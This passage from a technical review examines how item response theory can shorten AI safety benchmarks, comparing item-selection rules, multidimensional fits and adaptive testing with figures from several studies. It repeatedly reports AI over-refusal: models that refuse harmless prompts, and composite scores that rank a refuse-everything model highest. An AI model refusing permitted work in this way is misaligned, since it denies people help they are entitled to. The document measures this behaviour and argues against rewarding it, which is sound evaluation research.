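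The choice of judge can change how models compare. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) had two language models score the responses of 21 open-weight models. Across models, the over-refusal rates from the two judges correlated at 0.990, but the harmful-compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Rescoring the existing AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge would show how much of the third factor comes from string matching.

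The number of traits also depends on the item pool. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a single dominant factor in refusals on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages, and concludes that safety is unidimensional. That conclusion seems too broad, because a pool of only harmful prompts can't show whether the models that refuse them also refuse harmless ones.

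### How a safety scale can reward refusing everything

If an evaluator pooled 300 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and fitted a single scale to all of them, the one-dimensional fit by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggests that the scale would mostly measure readiness to refuse. In their fit, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench had loadings of +0.92 and +0.90, and OR-Bench-Hard had a loading of −0.64. The 25 items with the highest discrimination (a) would then all be harmful requests.

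In this example, a model that refuses everything passes 75% of the full pool but all 25 items chosen for the short test. A model that handles 90% of each kind of request correctly passes 90% of the full pool and roughly 90% of the short test. The short test therefore ranks the model that refuses everything above the better one, even though every chosen item separates models well.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoid this by giving OR-Bench-Hard its own fit. But a benchmark made up only of harmful requests has the same problem, and no choice of items from it will help, because none of them test whether a model also refuses harmless requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to resist harmful requests. The resulting models were matched on HarmBench safety, so those scores alone could not distinguish them,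 but one refused almost every harmless prompt in OR-Bench-Hard while the other stayed close to the original model.

It is less clear how common this trade-off is. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family, for example, scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the benign prompts. However, Al Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and concluded the two are effectively independent.

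That near-zero figure depends heavily on one model, Airavata-7B, which refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Excluding it from the published results changes the correlation to about −0.40 among the other 20 models, so models that over-refuse more tend to comply less with harmful requests. The tendency is moderate and has clear exceptions, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, which stayed below 1% on both kinds of error. Evaluators therefore have to measure a model's over-refusal because they can't infer it from its safety score.

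### Pointing the scores in the same direction

Evaluators often average several benchmarks into a composite score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well 25 adaptively chosen items reproduced the ranking of held-out models on different composites. The result depended almost entirely on whether the component benchmarks agreed in direction.

| Composite | Mean correlation between components | Rank correlation with the full composite, from 25 items |
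|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight benchmarks, as scored | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, as scored | −0.18 | 0.79 |

The first and last rows contain the same three benchmarks. Reversing the sign of one of them raised the recovery from 0.79 to 0.96.

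If each score has variance 1, the variance of the sum of three scores is 3 plus twice the sum of their three correlations. With the original scoring, this is 3 + 2(0.89 − 0.77 − 0.67) = 1.90. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes all three correlations positive and raises the variance to 7.66. The models are then spread about twice as widely on the composite, while the noise from using only a few items stays roughly the same, so a short test can rank them more reliably.

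With 25 randomly drawn items, reversing OR-Bench-Hard in the composite of all eight benchmarks also raised the rank correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a larger gain than any of the item-selection methods achieved over random sampling.

But the reversed composite is a poor safety score. It goes up when a model refuses harmful requests and also when it refuses harmless ones, so a model that refuses everything gets the highest score. It measures how readily a model refuses. Most developers would care more about how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart, which is closer to what the composite measures as originally scored. Models differ less on that, so ranking them on it takes more items. It is safest to report the two scores separately, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend whenever benchmarks separate into distinct abilities. They also ask evaluators who combine scores to justify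 the weights.

### Separate scales or one multidimensional model

Fitting each benchmark separately is simple and fairly stable with few models. It assumes that every item in a benchmark depends on the same single trait. A multidimensional item response model drops that assumption and gives each item a discrimination on every trait:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d)))

θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's positions on two traits, a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on them, and d sets how easy the item is. An item's overall discrimination is √(a₁² + a₂²), and the balance between a₁ and a₂ shows what it separates models on. For example, an item with a₁ = 1.5 and a₂ = 0 and another with a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 1.2 both have an overall discrimination of 1.5. If the first trait is safety and the second is reasoning, only the first item is a clean safety item.

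*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, is the largest such fit that includes safety data. It uses 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, ten from Ai2's safety suite and six on general reasoning. The fitting procedure had no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

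| Benchmark | Correlation with the reasoning dimension | Correlation with the safety dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | −0.90 |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks and benign prompts) | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless prompts) | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
| WMDP (hazardous knowledge) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

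The direction of a fitted dimension is arbitrary. The values are negative because the safer models are at the low end of the safety dimension in this fit.

The item-level results show that some benchmarks mix items that follow different dimensions, which an average score hides. In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts follow the safety dimension, while the benign ones, which test for over-refusal, lean towards general reasoning. Only 250 of the 2,250 items are benign, so they barely affect the overall score. HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, also follow the safety dimension much less than the rest of HarmBench. BBQ, which evaluators commonly count as a safety benchmark, mostly tracks reasoning. A BBQ item with high discrimination (a) in a separate fit may therefore separate models by reasoning rather than safety.

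BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of the responses that Ai2 withheld from the fit, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every item of a benchmark. This supports the idea that the differences between items are real. But all the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 says a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. A reasoning dimension was likely to appear because the pool included six reasoning benchmarks.

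Multidimensional models also need more data. The most complex fit by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had about 25,000 parameters for 134 models, and they kept the separate fits as their main analysis because those estimates were more stable. In an exploratory fit, rotating θ and a together also doesn't change any predicted probability. The software picks one rotation by convention, so the data alone don't determine which direction to call "safety".

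A confirmatory fit deals with this by specifying in advance which items belong to which trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, compares how well two confirmatory fits and exploratory fits with one to ten dimensions predict withheld responses. It cautions that extra dimensions "do not by themselves name the constructs", even when they improve prediction.

With fewer than 200 models, separate fits seem the better default for choosing items. A multidimensional fit is more useful for finding items that measure a different trait from the rest of their benchmark.

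### Checking the name against outside evidence

A trait called "safety" should correlate with other measures of safe behaviour and should not simply track capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made the check against capability well known. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They combined each model's results on a range of capability benchmarks into a single score, the first principal component, which captured about 70% of the variance among chat models. They then correlated this score with results on each safety benchmark.

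About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the correlation was 0.81, about as strong as that between the SAT and ACT mathematics sections. Three jailbreak tests had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. On WMDP, where wrong answers count as safe, the correlations were between −0.81 and −0.88. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting the correlation with capability for every new safety benchmark, but noted that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

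The TruthfulQA result suggests that the truthfulness factor found by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could largely measure knowledge. Their suite contained no capability benchmarks, so adding one or two capability scores to the factor analysis would help settle this.

Later work has made the link between safety and capability look less uniform. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, reports that this tendency is largely unrelated to capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the most capable and the most vulnerable models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the link can depend on the scoring rule. R-Judge asks models whether records of agent behaviour are unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU was 0.71 when scored by balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when scored only by how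 often a model recognised safe records as safe.

R-Judge's official score, F1, also rewards a model that labels every record "unsafe". About 53% of the records are unsafe, so that model would get an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Evaluators can run the same check on any set of safety items at no cost, by calculating what a model would score if it refused everything and if it refused nothing. If either score is near the top, the items don't measure safety on their own.

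Wang and colleagues also looked for agreement between safety tests. After adjusting for capability, scores on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. This suggests that both tests measure harmful compliance, although the uncertainty interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97. AgentHarm also counts failed attempts as safe, so an agent can score well because it is incompetent.

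Such checks are unreliable when they use few models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5.

Spagliardi and colleagues regard comparisons between safety benchmarks as ill-posed because the benchmarks target different kinds of harm. That is a good reason not to expect high correlations, but it also means that the scales they fitted have no outside check. A high discrimination parameter (*a*) on one of these scales is therefore best read as the item's agreement with that particular benchmark.

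### When different items favour different models

In the 2PL, a model with a higher θ has a higher chance of passing every item, whatever the items' discriminations. Real models may break this rule, with one doing better on some items and another on others. When this happens between known groups of models, psychometricians call it differential item functioning. The latent space item response model, or LSIRM, looks for such patterns without defining the groups in advance:

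log(P / (1 − P)) = θ + β − ‖z − w‖

θ is the model's overall performance and β is the item's easiness. The fit also places every model at a point z and every item at a point w on a two-dimensional map, and the last term is the distance between them. A model is more likely to pass items that lie close to it than its overall performance would suggest. *Mapping unobserved item-respondent interactions* (2020), which introduced the method, stresses that this is a map of interactions and not of abilities.

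Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, applied it to 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BBH, a reasoning benchmark. Items with the same correct answer were often close together on the map. In a task about who is lying, one model passed all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", while another did the opposite. Neither pattern looks much like reasoning, though both models scored close to 50%.

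Such habits can affect rankings a great deal. Luo and colleagues added a term for each model's tendency to do well on items with particular answers. Two models whose totals differed by 14 items had estimated tendencies in opposite directions. Removing this term from the scores moved one from 396th place to 814th and the other from 344th to 97th. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily better. In a smaller experiment with 17 models, a similar adjustment for option labels reduced agreement with a ranking based on the full text of the answers from 0.98 to 0.88.

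Nobody seems to have published an LSIRM map of safety items yet. For these items, the equivalent of "Yes" and "No" would be whether a model is rewarded for refusing or for answering. If a pool with both kinds of item split into those two groups, that would strongly suggest that the models differ in their readiness to refuse. Within a set of harmful requests, clusters might instead correspond to topics or judges, and someone would have to read the items to find out.

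LSIRM can't replace the 2PL for choosing items, because it extends the Rasch model and has no discrimination parameter. It also estimates two coordinates for every model and every item, and the fewer than 200 models in a safety dataset may be too few to estimate them well.

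## Choosing one short set of items for all models

After fitting the curves and learning roughly what the pool measures, the evaluator decides which items to keep. The simplest option is a fixed short test. Anyone can run it without special software, and the results are easy to compare because every model gets the same items. The alternative is to choose items for each model as it answers, which usually takes fewer items but produces a different test each time.

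### The selection rules

The most direct rule is to sort the items by discrimination, a, and keep the top 25, or as many as the budget allows. This selects the items with the steepest curves but ignores where on the ability scale those curves are steep.

Total Fisher information takes difficulty into account. The evaluator calculates each item's information at the estimated ability of every calibration model, adds up these values, and keeps the items with the largest totals. A steep item whose difficulty is far from every model's ability now gets a low total. However, the sum gives information the same weight whether the test already measures a model well or barely measures it. The chosen items therefore tend to have difficulties near the abilities where most models are concentrated.

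Spagliardi and colleagues also tried a greedy rule, which builds the test one item at a time:

1. Start with an empty test.
2. For each remaining item, calculate what every calibration model's standard error would be if that item were in the test.
3. Add the item that gives the smallest sum of standard errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the test is long enough.

The standard error is 1/√information, so adding information reduces it most for models that have little. Adding 0.25 to a model's total information cuts its standard error from 2 to 1.41 if the total was 0.25, but only from 0.50 to 0.49 if the total was 4. The greedy rule still depends on the fitted values of a and b, and on the assumption of local independence.

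A variant sorts the items into four equal groups by difficulty and takes one item from each group in turn, using the greedy criterion to choose within the group. This guarantees a spread of difficulty, but if nearly every model passes the easiest quarter of the pool, a quarter of the test goes to items that barely separate the models.

Two other rules need no fitted curves. In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) looked for items that can stand in for others. They objected that choosing items for discrimination tends to leave out very easy and very hard ones, so the short test no longer resembles the benchmark. Their method compares the probabilities that models assign to the correct answer. Those probabilities are often unavailable, so Spagliardi and colleagues adapted the method to 0s and 1s. They correlated each pair of items across the calibration models, grouped the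 items into as many clusters as the short test has items, and kept the most central item of each cluster. A model's score is its average over those items, weighted by cluster size.

This works badly when the clusters vary widely in size. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) used the original method to choose 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro. Of the resulting clusters, 47% contained a single item, and the largest 10% contained half of all items. Each item chosen from a large cluster had to represent dozens of others.

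*DISCO* (2025) keeps the items on which models disagree most. The reasoning is that if every model has a different overall score, the item with the most varied answers gives the most information about which model is answering, and so about its score. When answers are scored only 0 or 1, disagreement depends only on the pass rate and is greatest at 50%. An item that the stronger half of the models passes therefore ranks no higher than one that a random half passes.

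### A six-item example

Suppose an evaluator can keep three of six items, and equal numbers of models have abilities of −2, 0 and 2. The three steepest items all have a difficulty of −1.

| Item | a | b | Information at θ = −2 | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | −1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 2.1 | −1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 2.0 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.010 |
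| 4 | 1.5 | −2 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The next table gives the standard errors of the ability estimates from the three items that each rule selects.

| Rule | Items | SE at θ = −2 | SE at θ = 0 | SE at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest a | 1, 2, 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 6.39 |
| Total information | 1, 2, 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 6.39 |
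| Most disagreement | 2, 3, 5 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 2.89 |
| Greedy | 3, 5, 6 | 1.38 | 0.96 | 1.22 |

The highest-a rule chooses items that barely measure the strongest models. A model at θ = 2 passes items 1, 2 and 3 more than 99% of the time, so its answers give almost no information about its exact position. If these were safety items, the safest models would all look the same. Choosing by total information selects the same items because they provide so much information at the two lower levels that their totals are still the largest.

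The greedy rule chooses items that measure all three levels, but they aren't the best possible set. Items 1, 2 and 6 have a smaller sum of standard errors, 3.41 compared with 3.56. The greedy rule doesn't choose them because it starts with item 5, the best single item, and never removes an item.

No selection rule can make up for items that the pool lacks. When Zhou and colleagues estimated item difficulty on 11 capability benchmarks from the responses of 12 models, the difficulty of the hardest items rarely exceeded 1.0, while the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. Any short test made from those items would measure such models poorly.

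### Results on held-out models

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each of their three factors, from items that are informative across the range of ability. They compared each test with 100 random sets that took the same number of items from each benchmark. They used the same type of regression to convert results on the tests and the random sets into full scores, so only the choice of items differed.

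| Trait | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

An error of 0.047 is about 5 percentage points of the full score. Choosing the items reduced the error by 24% for refusal strictness and 15% for truthfulness, but by only 3% for contextual harm, which is too little to matter in practice. The ranking improved most for truthfulness. Part of that gain may come from avoiding items that the TruthfulQA judge scores erratically.

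The three traits also need separate tests. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues spread the same number of items over all eight benchmarks in one pooled test, the rank correlation for TruthfulQA fell from 0.73 to 0.60.

Spagliardi and colleagues compared the rules by the rank correlation between the short test and the full benchmark across 10 held-out models, averaged over many splits.

| Rule | AIR-Bench, 6 items | AIR-Bench, 38 items | Anthropic Red Team, 51 items | Anthropic Red Team, 260 items |
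|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Greedy within difficulty quartiles | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Total information | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Anchor Points, adapted | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| DISCO, adapted | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Random, ranked by pass rate | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Random, ranked by θ | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of ten models lowers the correlation by 0.012, so on AIR-Bench at 38 items, the rules differ from one another by at most about two such swaps. The set sizes also put random sets at a slight disadvantage, because the smaller size for each benchmark is where the adaptive test first reached 0.90, and the larger is the largest at which the adaptive test still beat random selection.

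On Anthropic Red Team, choosing 51 items by total information scored 0.68, which is below random selection and too far below the greedy rule's 0.87 to dismiss. This is probably because, as the six-item example suggests, the items with the largest totals cluster around the abilities of most models and give little information about the others. The adapted DISCO rule did best on this benchmark, probably because almost all models pass most of its items and choosing by disagreement avoids those items.

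The greedy rule is the safest default of the five. On every benchmark except SafetyBench, it scored between 0.85 and 0.90 at the size where the adaptive test first reached 0.90. The quartile variant was nearly as steady, at 0.84 to 0.90, while Anchor Points ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 and total information from 0.68 to 0.87. These ranges all exclude SafetyBench, where random sets eventually beat every informed rule.

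A short test can have a high rank correlation with the full benchmark and still put many pairs of similar models in the wrong order. Yauney and colleagues measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark for a short test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 items from MMLU-Pro, no method could do this for models less than 3.5 points apart. With 25 items and a group of 32 similar-sized models, the gap had to be at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs were closer than that. Safety scores can be even closer together. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models are within 5 points of each other, so a 25-item test is better suited to spotting unusually weak models than to ranking the rest.

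### Why random sets catch up

On the composite of all eight benchmarks, with over-refusal reversed, the fixed test by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues beat random sets at 10 to 50 items, but random sets did better above 50. On AIR-Bench, random sets also caught up at about 50 items.

One reason is that the error of a random set shrinks predictably. If a model passes a share p of the N items in the pool, the standard error of its pass rate on k random items is

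SE = √(p(1 − p)/k) × √((N − k)/(N − 1))

For a model that passes 80% of a large pool, the standard error is 8 percentage points with 25 items, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400. Rankings are more accurate than one would expect from these figures, because models share part of the error. A set that happens to be hard lowers every model's score, which *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calls a common shift. If two such models' item scores correlate at 0.7, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 6 points with 25 items, compared with 11 if their errors were independent.

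A chosen set improves more slowly as it grows because the best items go in first. The chosen items may also differ systematically from the full benchmark, for instance by leaving out very easy and very hard items. Adding more items of the same kind doesn't remove that bias.

Spagliardi and colleagues suggest another explanation for AIR-Bench: it has few highly discriminating items, which the informed rules select early, while larger random sets increasingly include the same items by chance. The first part is plausible, but the second is doubtful, because a random set of 50 items from a pool of 5,694 contains, on average, fewer than one of the 50 most discriminating items. More likely, 50 ordinary items together provide enough information to rank models that differ widely.

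Studies outside safety also find random sets hard to beat. Yauney and colleagues found that random sets of about 250 items or more were competitive on three large capability benchmarks. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that selection by Fisher information did not reliably beat random selection at any size tested, starting from 50 items. However, it compared each subset's ranking of models with a ranking from the same fitted statistical model, which almost any reasonably large subset can recover. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of audio models, selection based on item response theory did about as well as random selection when only 12 models were available for choosing the items.

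An evaluator usually draws only one random set, and averages over many sets hide how bad a single draw can be. Ling and colleagues found that most draws give small errors but a few give much larger ones. Their method, BestRand, runs five models on a random pool of items four times the size of the final test. It then draws 128 candidate sets from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores best match their scores on the whole pool. Across 44 text benchmarks and several test sizes, BestRand's average error was 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 for a single random draw. BestRand mainly reduces the common shift, so it should help more with absolute scores than with rankings.

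An evaluator building a test of a few hundred items therefore has little reason to fit item curves just to choose the items. The case for fitting them is strongest for tests with fewer than about 50 items.

### What the spread of discrimination predicts

Spagliardi and colleagues propose a quick way to predict whether informed selection will help. They calculate the coefficient of variation of a, which is its standard deviation across a benchmark's items divided by its mean. The result is 0 if every item has the same a. A high value usually means that a few items discriminate much better than the rest.

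The table compares it with the greedy rule's advantage over the better of the two random baselines, measured on each benchmark at the size where the adaptive test first reached 0.90.

| Benchmark | Coefficient of variation | Items in the test | Greedy | Random | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 0.97 | 78 | 0.85 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.92 | 6 | 0.88 | 0.74 | +0.14 |
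| Anthropic Red Team | 0.69 | 51 | 0.87 | 0.79 | +0.08 |
| HarmBench | 0.61 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.46 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.75 | +0.15 |

The coefficient predicts little here, although the comparison is rough because the test sizes differ. The benchmark with the lowest coefficient has the largest gain, and the one with the highest has none. Spagliardi and colleagues call the coefficient a rule of thumb and point out that HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests don't fit it.

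Two likely reasons are that estimation error probably inflates the WMDP figure and that the coefficient ignores difficulty. On SimpleSafetyTests, the adapted DISCO rule scored 0.92 without using *a*, which suggests that much of the gain there comes from avoiding items that nearly every model passes. Holding out some models and comparing the chosen set with random sets of the same size is more reliable and requires no new responses.

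### tinyBenchmarks, metabench and their successors

Much of this work builds on two projects from 2024 that shortened capability benchmarks. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) described each item by its fitted parameters, grouped similar items into clusters, and kept the item nearest the centre of each. They used the fitted curves to predict a model's results on items it had not answered. With 100 of MMLU's 14,000 items, they estimated models' scores with an average error of about 2 points. They also tried clustering items by which models had passed them, as the adapted Anchor Points rule does. This method became less accurate on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology or finance, while clustering by fitted parameters became only slightly less accurate.

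In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) argued that such clusters may cover the ability range poorly. They divided the range into quantiles and kept the most informative item in each, which prevents the bunching in the six-item example. Using responses from more than 5,000 models, they reduced six benchmarks from 28,632 items to 858. On five of the six, the chosen items predicted full scores better than any of 10,000 random sets of the same size.

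Those tests had between 93 and 237 items per benchmark, well above the number at which random sets did as well as chosen ones in the safety studies. The results may differ because Kipnis and colleagues had data on more than 25 times as many models as either safety study. Even so, the chosen items often beat the best random set by only a small margin. On TruthfulQA, the error was 1.56 points for the chosen items and 1.70 for the best random set.

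Newer methods have since outperformed tinyBenchmarks and metabench. Hofmann and colleagues used both as baselines for their adaptive method. For fixed tests, BestRand had a lower average error than tinyBenchmarks on the 44 text benchmarks (2.9 points compared with 3.7), but each method had only five models to learn from, which is very few for fitting item curves. With hundreds or thousands of models, BestRand was only comparable to the strongest alternatives.

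*Scales++* (2025) selects items by the cognitive demands of each question, without using models' past responses. With 0.25% of the items on the Open LLM Leaderboard, it predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2 points. Cognitive demands suit questions that test knowledge and reasoning, but a version for refusal tests would need to rate other features, such as how harmful a request is and how well its purpose is disguised.

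## Choosing items adaptively for each model

For any given model, some items in a fixed short test will be too easy or too hard to reveal much. Computerised adaptive testing (CAT) chooses the next item based on the model's answers so far. The items get harder if the model keeps passing and easier if it keeps failing.

### The adaptive loop

The evaluator starts with a pool of items that already have fitted values of a and b, and then works through a loop:

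1. Set the model's estimated ability to θ = 0, the average of the calibration models.
2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate.
3. Give the model the item with the most information and score the response as 0 or 1.
4. Re-estimate θ from all the responses so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the test reaches a set length or the standard error falls below a set value.

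Step 4 needs a prior on ability. If a model has passed its only item, a higher θ always fits that response better, so without a prior the estimate would be infinite. Both safety studies use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and take the most probable θ given the prior and the responses. That is the value of θ that solves

−θ + Σ a(x − P) = 0

Here x is the observed 0 or 1 on an item, P is the 2PL probability of passing it at θ, and the sum runs over the items given so far. The term −θ comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards 0. Each pass adds a(1 − P) and each fail subtracts aP, so surprising results on steep items move the estimate most. The standard error is

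SE = 1 / √(1 + sum of the information from all items given)

where the 1 under the root is the prior's contribution.

### Two steps of a test

Suppose the pool has four items. The table gives the information from each one at the three estimates that the test passes through.

| Item | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | Information at θ = 0.52 | Information at θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | used | used |
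| B | 2 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 | used |
| C | 2 | −1 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Item A gives the most information at θ = 0, so the model gets it first. The model passes, and the new estimate has to satisfy −θ + 2(1 − P) = 0, where P is the chance of passing A. At θ = 0.52, P is 0.74 and 2 × 0.26 = 0.52, so the estimate moves to 0.52. The standard error falls from 1 to 0.75.

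Item B is now the best choice because its steeper curve outweighs the fact that item D's difficulty is closer to the new estimate. The model fails B, and the estimate drops to about 0.3, with a standard error of 0.63. At θ = 0.3, the terms in the equation sum to zero, with about 0.70 from the pass on A, −0.40 from the fail on B, and −0.30 from the prior. The next item is D.

Failing B lowers the estimate by only 0.2 because a model at 0.52 had a 72% chance of failing it. A pass was less likely, so it would have raised the estimate by more, to 1.10.

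Some versions of the loop add randomness. ATLAS, the system in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), draws each item after the first at random from the five most informative, so that models do not all get the same few items. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, pick the first item at random from the whole pool. Fluid Benchmarking, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, instead starts every model with the same item.

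### When to stop

Both safety studies used the simplest stopping rule, a fixed number of items. The evaluator then knows in advance how much testing each model will need, but the estimates are more precise for some models than for others.

The usual alternative is to stop once the standard error falls below a threshold. The standard error is one over the square root of the total information, so a threshold of 0.3 requires 1/0.3² = 11.1 units, of which the prior supplies 1. Items with discrimination a = 2 and a difficulty close to the model's ability add about 1 unit each, so the test needs 11 of them. With a = 1 it needs 41. A threshold of 0.1 would take 99 items even with a = 2.

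The right threshold depends on how far apart the models are. If two models each have a standard error of 0.3, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.42, so an evaluator can be reasonably confident which is ahead only if they are at least about 0.8 apart. Hofmann and colleagues stopped once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. For one model on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

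Stopping at a fixed standard error leads to long tests for models that are too strong or too weak for the question pool. Zheng and colleagues tested 38 models on a private pool of 2,815 medical questions that more than 40,000 medical students had answered. With a threshold of about 0.3, the average test had 37 questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 23, but OpenAI's o1 needed 73 because its ability of 2.25 was well above the difficulty of the hardest question, 1.44.

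Safety pools are likely to have the same problem with the safest models. For a model at θ = 3, an item with a = 2 and b = 1 gives 0.07 units of information, so reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take more than 140 such items. Evaluators therefore also need a maximum test length. ATLAS stops at 500 items regardless of the standard error, and it uses at least 30 so that a few lucky answers can't end a test early.

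If a test is only meant to show whether a model reaches a required level, it could stop once the estimate is, say, two standard errors from that level. Neither safety study tried this stopping rule, although many safety decisions depend only on whether a model reaches such a level.

### Why the reported standard error is too small

The standard error formula accounts only for chance in the model's responses. It treats a and b as exact, as both safety studies and Hofmann and colleagues do when they estimate a new model's ability. But a and b are themselves estimates, and in the safety studies they come from fewer than 200 models.

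An error in an item's difficulty carries over to the ability estimate. If the fitted b is too high, a model that passes the item gets credit for passing a harder one. The error in the ability estimate is close to the average of the difficulty errors, weighted by each item's information. Suppose a test has 16 items that give 1 unit of information each. Leaving out the prior, the reported standard error is 0.25. If the difficulties have independent errors of about 0.5, their average adds an error of 0.5/√16 = 0.125, and the combined standard error is 0.28.

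That is a modest increase, but the errors may not be independent, because every item was calibrated on the same few models. If the errors run in the same direction, a longer test won't average them out.

Errors in discrimination can matter more. If the 16 items have a fitted discrimination of 2 but a true discrimination of 1.5, each gives 0.56 units of information instead of 1, so the standard error is at least 0.33 rather than the reported 0.25. Adaptive tests are prone to this because picking the items that appear most informative favours those with overestimated discrimination.

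The ATLAS results suggest that the gap can be large. With a stopping threshold of 0.1, the ability estimates differed from those based on the full pool by an average of 0.155 on WinoGrande, another commonsense test, and 0.157 on HellaSwag. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average difference would be about 0.08. On HellaSwag, tightening the threshold from 0.3 to 0.1 lengthened the average test from 30 items to 41 but only reduced the difference from 0.165 to 0.157, so chance in the responses was probably not the main source of error. But on TruthfulQA, the average difference was 0.064, about what the threshold implies. Errors in the item parameters could explain these results, but so could a pool that measures more than one trait.

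The prior can also make the reported standard error too small. Zheng and colleagues simulated tests with exactly correct item parameters and stopped each test when the reported standard error reached 0.5, but the typical error was 0.72. They spread the simulated abilities evenly from −3.5 to 3.5, and in short tests a standard-normal prior pulls estimates of extreme abilities strongly towards the average. It would do the same to the estimate for a new model that is much safer than the calibration models.

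Evaluators can account for uncertainty in the item parameters without collecting more responses. They can refit the items on many resampled sets of calibration models, re-estimate the new model's ability with each set of parameters, and add the variance of those estimates to the squared standard error. This doesn't correct for the effect of the prior or for items that measure something other than the intended ability.

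### Results on safety benchmarks

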